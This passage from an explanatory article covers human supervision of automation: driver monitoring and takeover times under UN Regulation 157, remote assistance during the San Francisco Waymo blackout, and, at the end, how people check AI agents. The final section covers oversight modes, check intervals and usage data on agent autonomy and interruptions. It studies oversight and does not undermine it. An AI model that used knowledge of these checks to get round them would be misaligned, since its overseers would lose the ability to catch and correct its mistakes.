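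Two American crashes in October 2025 added to the pressure. In each, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane with a driver assistance system engaged, another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. In its reports to the US regulator, Tesla blacked out the account of what happened. The cars may have stopped because of a fault, or because the drivers had not responded to alerts, since some systems stop the car as a last resort. Unlike a Mars rover, which can wait safely wherever it stops, a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard like the one the San Antonio driver failed to see.

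### Can monitoring keep drivers attentive?

Some researchers think people should not supervise driving automation at all, so better monitoring is the wrong remedy. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, describe a study in which Banks and colleagues filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road. The drivers trusted the system too much and showed signs of complacency. Banks and colleagues suggested that either the person should keep control of the steering, the speed or both, or the car should drive entirely by itself, as at level 4.

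Experiments with simulated failures give this view some support. Strand and colleagues found that more drivers failed to respond when the car had been controlling both steering and speed than when it had controlled speed alone. When an emergency arose in an experiment by De Waard and colleagues, about half of the participants made errors that suggested complacency.

Several studies on real roads also found that drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with level 2 systems than when they drove by hand. Improving the automation may increase this distraction. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers did other things considerably more with a newer system than with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system could steer for longer without interruption.

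A camera also can't detect what a driver expects the car to do. Victor and colleagues found that drivers may see a hazard and still not act because they expect the automation to handle it. A monitor that tracks only the eyes would not warn these drivers.

The case for monitoring rests partly on evidence that longer looks away from the road are more dangerous. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator, drivers had no collisions after looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, but they responded more slowly and collided more often after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. A monitor that kept looks away short would therefore probably help. But those drivers were steering by hand, so the experiment does not show how much a monitor would help someone who had been watching a car drive itself for an hour.

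Designers can also give drivers more to do. Some level 2 systems make it easy for the driver to steer along with the car. These systems hold the lane less precisely, but they keep drivers more engaged. This approach requires hands on the wheel, so it would mean giving up hands-free driving.

Another option is to hand back control from time to time. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, people monitored automation better after a period of manual control. But Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator controlled the car better when it handed over on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had been looking away. Returning control in response to distraction may therefore be badly timed.

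Fewer than 5% of the studies that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended avoiding the supervisor's role altogether. That isn't strong support for the role, because they had searched for research on keeping people engaged in it.

The time budget does not rule out supervising a level 2 car. On the road in San Antonio, one proper look every eight seconds, or 450 an hour, would have been enough, though on most trips none of those looks would reveal a stopped car. A strict monitor can probably make drivers look that often, but it is much less certain that it can keep them ready to act on what they see. For stopped cars, it would be safer to rely on better emergency braking or a lower speed limit for the automation.

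The benefit that would justify the risk is also uncertain. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars with level 2 systems to similar cars with only crash avoidance features such as emergency braking. The level 2 systems did not lower crash rates further, and IIHS concluded that they are mainly a convenience.

Crash reports can't settle the question for BlueCruise either. Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with it (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). By December 2025, Ford had reported 35 level 2 crashes to NHTSA, three of them fatal, while Tesla had reported 2,439. The NTSB suspects that much of this difference comes from how the companies find out about crashes, since most of Tesla's reports began with data the cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners'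 forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

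## Eyes-off driving: how long a driver needs to take over

Both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes were supposed to be watching the road. In a level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film and has to take over only when the car prompts them. The time budget therefore no longer includes regular looks at the road and depends instead on how early the car detects that it is reaching its limits. U, the time to understand, is likely to be longer because the driver may not have looked at the road for half an hour.

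### The request and the ten seconds

The main international rules for these cars are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers cars that drive themselves on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. When it can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. At 130 km/h, the highest speed allowed, a request that the driver ignores goes like this:

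| Seconds after the request | What the car does | Distance covered (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a warning, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its own screens | 0 |
| 4 at the latest | Makes the warning more urgent and adds vibration | 144 |
| 10 at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 |
| 19 | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 |

The regulation calls the last stage a minimum risk manoeuvre. It normally limits braking to 4 m/s², and a gentler stop takes longer. For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver early enough that it can still stop before the exit. At full speed, that means at least 524 metres before it. For unexpected events such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must prompt the driver as soon as it detects them.

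If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 5 m/s², the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve without waiting for the driver to take over. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

The driver has to stay in the seat, belted and awake. The car checks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must detect at least two of them within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it requests a takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after giving these signs could therefore sleep for about 55 seconds before the car begins to stop (30 + 15, plus 10 after the takeover request). At 130 km/h that is about 2 km. The car is still driving itself during this time, but nobody is available to take over if needed.

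### Sensor range at 130 km/h

The first version of the regulation, which took effect in January 2021 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h. To go faster than 60, a car must be able to change lanes during a stopping manoeuvre, and its sensors must reach further ahead:

| Speed (km/h) | Distance covered in 10 seconds (metres) | Minimum sensor range (metres) | Time to cover that range (seconds) | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² (metres) |
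|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 167 | 46 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 100 | 278 | 90 | 3.2 | 77 |
| 130 | 361 | 150 | 4.2 | 130 |

At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum detection range would hit a stationary obstacle 4.2 seconds after detecting it if it didn't brake, so it can't give the driver ten seconds to respond. It has to start braking within about half a second to stop in time. On a road so slippery that it can brake only at 3 m/s², it could drive no faster than about 100 km/h and still stop within the same range.

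The ten seconds are useful only if the car can drive safely until the driver takes over, so the regulation requires it to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it drives itself. BlueCruise left that task to the driver above 65 mph.

### What the experiments measured

Much of the early research tested drivers in harder conditions than these, with an obstacle ahead that the car did not respond to. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h, told them the system was flawless, and gave them a demanding visual task on a tablet or a centre-console screen. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a warning sounded. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had 7. Another group drove the same road by hand, without a warning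 sound.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 seconds | 3.10 seconds |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 seconds | 3.65 seconds |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers with less time responded sooner but not better. Some stopped completely when they could have driven around the crash, and two swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with 7 seconds, drivers who had been looking at the tablet braked or steered about three times as hard as those who had been driving by hand. This difference was statistically significant, although the groups were small, with 28 drivers analysed after automated driving and 13 in the manual group.

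People take much longer when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control at their own pace while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. At a simulated 70 mph, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. The longest time is well over the regulation's ten seconds, but that driver may have been able to take over faster.

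The largest collection of results is from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Where studies had compared two conditions directly, the average differences were:

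| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Traffic nearby (few studies) | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound added to a visual warning (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

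Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when they are about to crash. They found no consistent effect of age, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't have to. The result for handheld devices shows a gap in the regulation, which requires the car to turn off films on its own screens but can't ensure that the driver puts down a phone. Practice also matters, and drivers get little of it if they seldom have to take over.

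### Hands on the wheel

A takeover time usually ends with the driver's first deliberate movement of the brake or steering wheel. By then the driver has control of the car but may know little about the surrounding traffic. Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler timed the earlier steps in 2014, and a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, also from 2014, followed drivers for longer after the handover. The results come from different experiments, so they give only a rough sequence:

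| Step | Time after the handover or request | Distance at 130 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds | 25 to 33 |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 to 1.8 seconds | 54 to 65 |
| First deliberate braking or steering | 2.1 to 3.7 seconds | 74 to 132 |
| Steady steering | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,264 to 1,444 |

Ten seconds is plenty for the first three steps but not for the last. Poor awareness of other traffic is more dangerous than unsteady steering, which may be harmless on an empty motorway. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane was always empty, so nobody hit a car in the blind spot. The co-pilot of Air France 447 also had the controls without understanding the situation.

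Many experiments still stop measuring early. *Highly automated driving* (2025) gave drivers eight seconds to regain control and counted pressing a button on the steering wheel as regaining it. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) gave drivers five seconds and also timed a button press. Using a button press makes the results easy to compare, but a driver can press a button without understanding anything about the road.

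The regulation partly addresses this problem. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system switches off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance that they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. But a driver who steers or brakes firmly enough can switch it off without passing that check. After a handover, the car may help with the steering and gradually reduce that help, and its emergency braking must stay on. These aids are useful because they work regardless of how much the driver has understood.

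### Slow drivers and the average

A car that gave drivers only the average takeover time would leave many of them too little time. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take far longer, a pattern commonly described with a log-normal distribution. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then 3.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. These figures are invented, and the spread is wider than Gold and colleagues measured, to allow for more varied drivers and conditions.

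| Time allowed (seconds) | Drivers too late, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 3.4 (the average) | 401 |
| 5 | 153 |
| 7 | 45 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.6 |

Under the log-normal curve, one driver in 125 needs more than ten seconds to take over. A symmetrical bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put the figure at only about one in 7,000. For only one driver in 10,000 to need more time than the car allows, the car would have to allow about 19 seconds, or 700 metres at 130 km/h.

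Even this optimistically assumes that everyone responds eventually. If one driver in 1,000 is asleep or ill and never responds, allowing more time can't bring the failure rate below one in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages reported in studies exclude people who don't react. They also say that their analysis can't be used to decide how much time is safe, since crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

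Researchers have known for years that some drivers take much longer than average to take over. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which announced Eriksson and Stanton's results, urged designers to consider the whole range of takeover times as well as the average. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, repeated the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large share of drivers.

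*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations to give drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. On average, the recommended time was 6 seconds longer than drivers took to respond. The paper proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

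This could help with drivers who are holding a phone or are visibly tired. But the prediction has to be right about the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict because they are rare. Even if the car correctly predicts that a driver needs 15 seconds, it can't give that much notice of something it detects 4 seconds ahead.

### Mercedes-Benz and BMW drop level 3

There is much less evidence from real roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably employees testing the cars and watching the road, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading a book would take over.

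The level 3 cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold to the public never drove themselves at the top speed the regulation allows. Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States, as Carscoops reports. The American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, by day and in good weather, according to InsideEVs. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked at up to 60 km/h. It could drive in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, but BMWBlog lists roadworks, toll plazas, rain and wintry weather among its limits.

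Mercedes and BMW have now both withdrawn these systems from their updated luxury cars. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that BMW planned to drop its system in the 7 Series update of April 2026, two years after introducing it. The technology was expensive, drivers could use it in few situations, and BMW said demand was too low to make a profit. Getting approval state by state in the United States was also difficult for Mercedes, according to WardsAuto. *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* (heise online) suggests that customers were not attracted by a system that worked only up to 95 km/h and could ask them to take over within a few seconds.

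None of these reasons is evidence that drivers took over badly. The systems ran at low speeds in easy conditions and, with so little demand, probably produced few difficult takeovers to learn from.

Their replacements are faster but require more of the driver. In *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, Ashby (2026) reports that Mercedes will offer hands-free motorway driving in Germany at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026, but the driver must always be ready to take over. In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, DeMattia reports that the American version will work at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on approved roads. The owner of an older S-Class could watch a film in slow traffic, but the owner of a new one will have to supervise the car at motorway speed and will face the same problems of attention as a Ford driver. Mercedes says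 that levels 3 and 4 will return but has not said when.

### If the driver never responds

A car that can reach safety by itself does not depend on how fast its driver responds. This is the best way to handle the drivers who are slowest to take over, because it also works when a driver has fainted.

The stopping manoeuvre gives slow drivers more time as well. In the example, 8 drivers in 1,000 have not responded after ten seconds, but a car at 130 km/h takes at least 9 more seconds to stop. The driver can still take over while it brakes, and only about one driver in 9,000 would need longer than the 19 seconds. The other late drivers would take over a car that was slowing down, perhaps to 40 km/h, with much faster traffic coming up behind.

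How safe the driver is after the car stops depends on where it stops. The regulation requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, but it may stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere safer. A car limited to 60 km/h does not need to be able to change lanes. Stopping in the lane is usually tolerable in a traffic jam because the vehicles behind are moving slowly. It is much more dangerous if the jam clears while the car is stopping, because the car then becomes a hazard like the stopped Honda in San Antonio.

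Faster cars must be able to change lanes, but doing so requires a gap in the traffic and somewhere to go. They may not change lanes if a failure prevents them from doing so safely. A broken rear sensor could therefore make the car stop and also keep it in the fast lane. Backup sensors make this less likely, but they add to the cost of a technology that customers already found too expensive.

Some researchers recommend that, in certain situations, the car stop automatically instead of asking the driver to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two such recommendations, from Butmee and colleagues and from Pipkorn and colleagues, whose studies found that drivers were almost unable to regain stable control in some cases. An automatic stop makes sense when there is too little time for a driver to recover, but using it more widely would leave more cars standing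 on motorways. When there is time to ask, a request lets an alert driver keep the car moving.

A car that could always find a safe place to stop would be at level 4 on that road, and its driver could sleep. Somebody would still have to get it moving again. Under the regulation, a car that has stopped itself this way may not drive off without manual input, and its driver can't switch the system back on until they have restarted the car.

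## Driverless taxis: one remote helper for many vehicles

A level 4 car can stop safely without a driver, but it may then need someone to tell it how to go on. Nobody on board a driverless taxi has that job, so the car contacts a helper in an office, sometimes on another continent. One helper can look after dozens of cars as long as few of them need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo taxis needed help at once. Some stood still for so long that they held up buses, firefighters and an ambulance.

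### Driving a car and answering its questions

A remote driver steers and brakes while watching video from the car. As with the remote arm, delay is dangerous because corrections based on an old picture can make an error grow. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in that time.

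In remote assistance, the car steers and brakes itself, and the helper only responds to its requests for help, such as by confirming whether a road is closed or suggesting a way round an obstacle. If the car is standing still, a response that takes ten seconds usually only delays the trip by ten seconds.

In February 2026 Markey asked seven American companies what their remote staff may do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' replies with figures that some of them later gave Markey's office:

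| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
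| Waymo | Advise, and move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 |

Waymo has never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's low speed limit makes delay more tolerable, since a car at 10 mph moves only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

A car stopped at a junction can wait minutes for a free helper, so an extra tenth of a second of communication delay hardly matters. Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay in reaching its helpers in the Philippines, which would be a serious objection if they were driving the cars remotely.

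The companies also say their cars reject unsafe advice. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. This protection is weaker when the helper is wrong about the thing the car was unsure of. The NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a helper.

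### How many cars per helper

Suppose a car drives safely by itself for a time N, called the neglect time, and then needs help for a time h. While it is driving, the helper can attend to N/h other cars in turn. Including the first car, the limit is

number of cars = N/h + 1

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for the maximum number of vehicles one person can handle. A remotely driven car needs attention all the time, so the fan-out is one. If a car drives itself for 19.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the helper has time to help 39 other cars while it drives, so the fan-out is 39 + 1 = 40.

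A helper could serve 40 cars without making any of them wait only if the cars took turns on a perfect timetable. Real requests sometimes overlap, and at other times the helper has nothing to do. Queueing theory gives the average wait if requests are independent and the time each one takes varies randomly around 30 seconds:

| Cars for one helper | Share of time the helper is busy | Average wait before help begins |
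|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 49% | 24 seconds |
| 30 | 72% | 58 seconds |
| 40 | 90% | 2 minutes 17 seconds |
| 50 | 99% | 5 minutes 21 seconds |

With 40 cars, the helper is still idle a tenth of the time, but can't use that time to handle requests that arrive later during busy periods.

If ten helpers share 300 cars instead of each covering a separate 30, the average wait drops from 58 seconds to less than 4, because a car waits only when all ten are busy. Waymo's helpers work in a shared pool, and the company says the average request gets an answer in "a matter of seconds".

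That calculation assumes that the cars request help independently of one another. Suppose the power fails in a district where 100 of the 300 cars are driving. Each of these cars has to request help at a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving, and it stands still until it gets an answer. The other 200 cars request help as often as before.

| | Normal day | Power failure |
|---|---|---|
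| Requests per minute if no car had to wait | 15 | 50 |
| Requests that ten helpers can answer per minute | 20 | 20 |
| Average wait | Under 4 seconds | 5.7 minutes |
| Cars standing still, out of 300 | About 8 | About 124 |

The queue grows until so many cars are stuck that few moving cars are left to request help. About 48 of the stationary cars are in places where the lights still work, but they are stuck because they share a queue with the cars in the blackout. Sharing a queue kept waits short on a normal day, but now it spreads the delay. A refinery fault that sets off dozens of alarms overloads an operator in much the same way.

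### Experiments with several vehicles

People reach their limit before they are busy all the time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. In the example above, one helper reaches that point at about 30 cars rather than 40.

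In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell then added the time drones spend waiting for the operator's attention to the fan-out formula. This lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost track of the situation. The prediction fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions.

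Remote assistance avoids part of this problem because the car calls for help, and the helper does not have to notice that it is in trouble. But a car that fails to detect the trouble will not call. The helper also starts each request knowing nothing about the street, so h has to include the time the helper takes to understand it.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power failure affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars may treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and cross without help. Sometimes a car asks a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it first put cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power failures.

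According to Waymo's Senate reply, its cars settle the vast majority of their questions before a helper responds. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has asked for confirmation waits for the answer, so a slow answer at the dark traffic lights kept the car where it was.

Waymo's filing and the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) give most of the timeline:

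| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and for several hours Waymo's cars cope well |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation where the failure began and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:28 pm | The city asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 pm | The city calls again about the same car, and Waymo suspends its taxi service |
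| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. One city bus or tram lost 41 minutes.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, though some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars and reported more than 1,500. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved, while the city counted at least four.

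By a rough calculation, the helpers could easily have fallen behind. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026. If that many had served only these 829 cars, with all the cars out at once, each helper would have had about 12. At 30 seconds per check, 12 cars would take up all of a helper's time if each needed a check every six minutes. In a city with a traffic light every few blocks, a car could easily need checks more often than that.

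City emergency dispatchers faced a second queue when they called Waymo's hotline. Their 31 calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, five calls to the hotline had brought no effective response.

A taxi that stops to ask a remote helper what to do can block an ambulance, and the patient waiting for that ambulance may come to harm within minutes. Stopping seems safe because the stationary taxi is in little danger itself.

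Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an operational management failure, not a software failure. Waymo had time to act, since the first lights had been dark for almost six hours when it suspended the service. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said that it wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. But software also contributed. As the fleet grew, Waymo kept a rule that had suited a small fleet but now made hundreds of cars depend on one pool of people.

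Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added.

### Staffing figures and rules

Waymo had about 70 helpers for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. About half of the helpers were in the Philippines. At 400,000 trips a week, less than two minutes of helper time was available per trip. Waymo treats its official ratio as a trade secret and, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how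 often their cars need help. Without N and h, outsiders can't judge whether 43 cars per helper is too many.

California now has two laws that deal with such failures. Assembly Bill 1777 required companies to have, by July 2026, a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also lets police cite the manufacturer for traffic violations and sets rules for keeping cars out of emergency areas, according to *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026). Senate Bill 1246 allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, and requires operators to provide stronger support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

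One version of Senate Bill 1246 called for one remote worker for every three cars, and an analysis from the California Legislature records a proposal to relax this to one for every five. Even at that ratio, 3,000 cars in service would need 600 people on duty. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars need help. The fan-out formula supports that objection, because a car that needs help once a day requires far less staff than one that needs it every ten minutes. But a ratio based on an ordinary day would be no use in a blackout. Setting a limit on waiting time and testing it with a simulated surge of requests would show more directly whether cars get help quickly enough.

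Another version, summarised by CalMatters, required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That would keep the connection from becoming the bottleneck, but the cars would also need enough remote helpers.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Cummings, who ran the missile and drone studies, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance. Germany's national rules, in place since 2021, require a human technical supervisor who can remotely switch off a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must still be able to reach a safe state by itself.

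### More helpers or more authority for the car

In the example with 300 cars, the company could cut the average wait in a blackout to about five seconds by having 28 helpers instead of 10. Or it could let the cars cross most dark junctions without asking. If each car in the blackout asked only once every 15 minutes of driving, the original ten helpers could respond in about eight seconds.

Extra helpers keep a person's judgement in the decision, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Calling them in takes time, and Waymo's helpers must be certified for each type of request. They also cannot help if a disaster cuts the connection to the cars. San Francisco's agencies want companies to plan for earthquakes, which could knock out power and communications together.

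Giving the cars more authority works at any scale and needs no connection, but they may go when they should wait. In a blackout, police often direct traffic by hand, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with this. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had already banned them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). One had tried to pass a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). These faults may be unrelated to the changes made after the blackout, but they show what can go wrong when a car misreads a junction and proceeds without requesting remote help. Every car runs the same software,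 so the whole fleet can repeat the mistake.

If helpers often stopped cars from making mistakes, Waymo removed a real protection when it dropped the checks. But if they nearly always confirmed that the car could go, the checks added little safety and caused the queue. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show which is true, because the cars may have asked for help at the hardest ones. Markey asked how often a helper's answer changes what a car does, and Waymo declined to say.

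A company can also reduce the number of cars before the queue builds up. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and makes fewer taxis available if they are overloaded. This loses fares and leaves some people without a ride, but it doesn't require finding extra staff within minutes or having the cars take new risks. Waymo reduced the number of cars in San Francisco about an hour after requests had surged. Its new alert should allow it to act sooner.

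All of these measures depend on cars that can still move. On 4 July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco lasted so long that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). No remote helper can move a car with a flat battery. The proposals for Senate Bill 1246 included a requirement that local technicians reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, which would be hard in a traffic jam.

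## AI agents: how much work to allow between human checks

Like a driverless taxi that is unsure of a junction, an AI agent can stop and ask for help, but most of its work consists of quick actions on a computer, such as reading files, editing code, running commands and sending messages. A language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next one, until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. One mistake can affect every later action. If a coding agent misreads a failed test and edits the wrong file, the results of that edit may mislead it again.

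### Four ways to check an agent

People usually supervise agents in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them:

| Setting | What the person does | If the person is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Accepts or refuses each request before the agent acts | The agent waits |
| Approve a plan | Agrees to a list of steps, which the agent then carries out | The agent waits at the start but not afterwards |
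| Watch and interrupt | Follows the work and stops it if something looks wrong | The agent carries on |
| Review afterwards | Checks the finished work | Any harm has already happened |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a similar scale in 2025, with five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs the agent throughout, and a collaborator shares the work with it. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver is needed only for risky steps or when the agent gets stuck, and an observer watches and can stop the agent. The scale treats autonomy as the designer's choice, so even a very capable agent can be set to a low level.

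The interval between checks can be measured in actions as well as minutes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that prompts an agent to review its results before reporting them if the agent has used its tools 10 times or worked for 5 minutes. Counting actions makes sense because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in five minutes. The Perseverance team set its position checks in metres for the same reason.

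### What users do in practice

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents that customers built on its models. The median turn, measured from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly.

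Experienced users let the agent do more without asking, but they also interrupted it more:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving actions to actively watching. That may be right, but people who stop approving each action also leave more mistakes to interrupt, and they may be attempting harder tasks. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many mistakes users failed to interrupt, the number that matters most for safety.

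The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

Across customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Agents have become more capable since the study ended in early 2026, so the longest turns may well be longer now.

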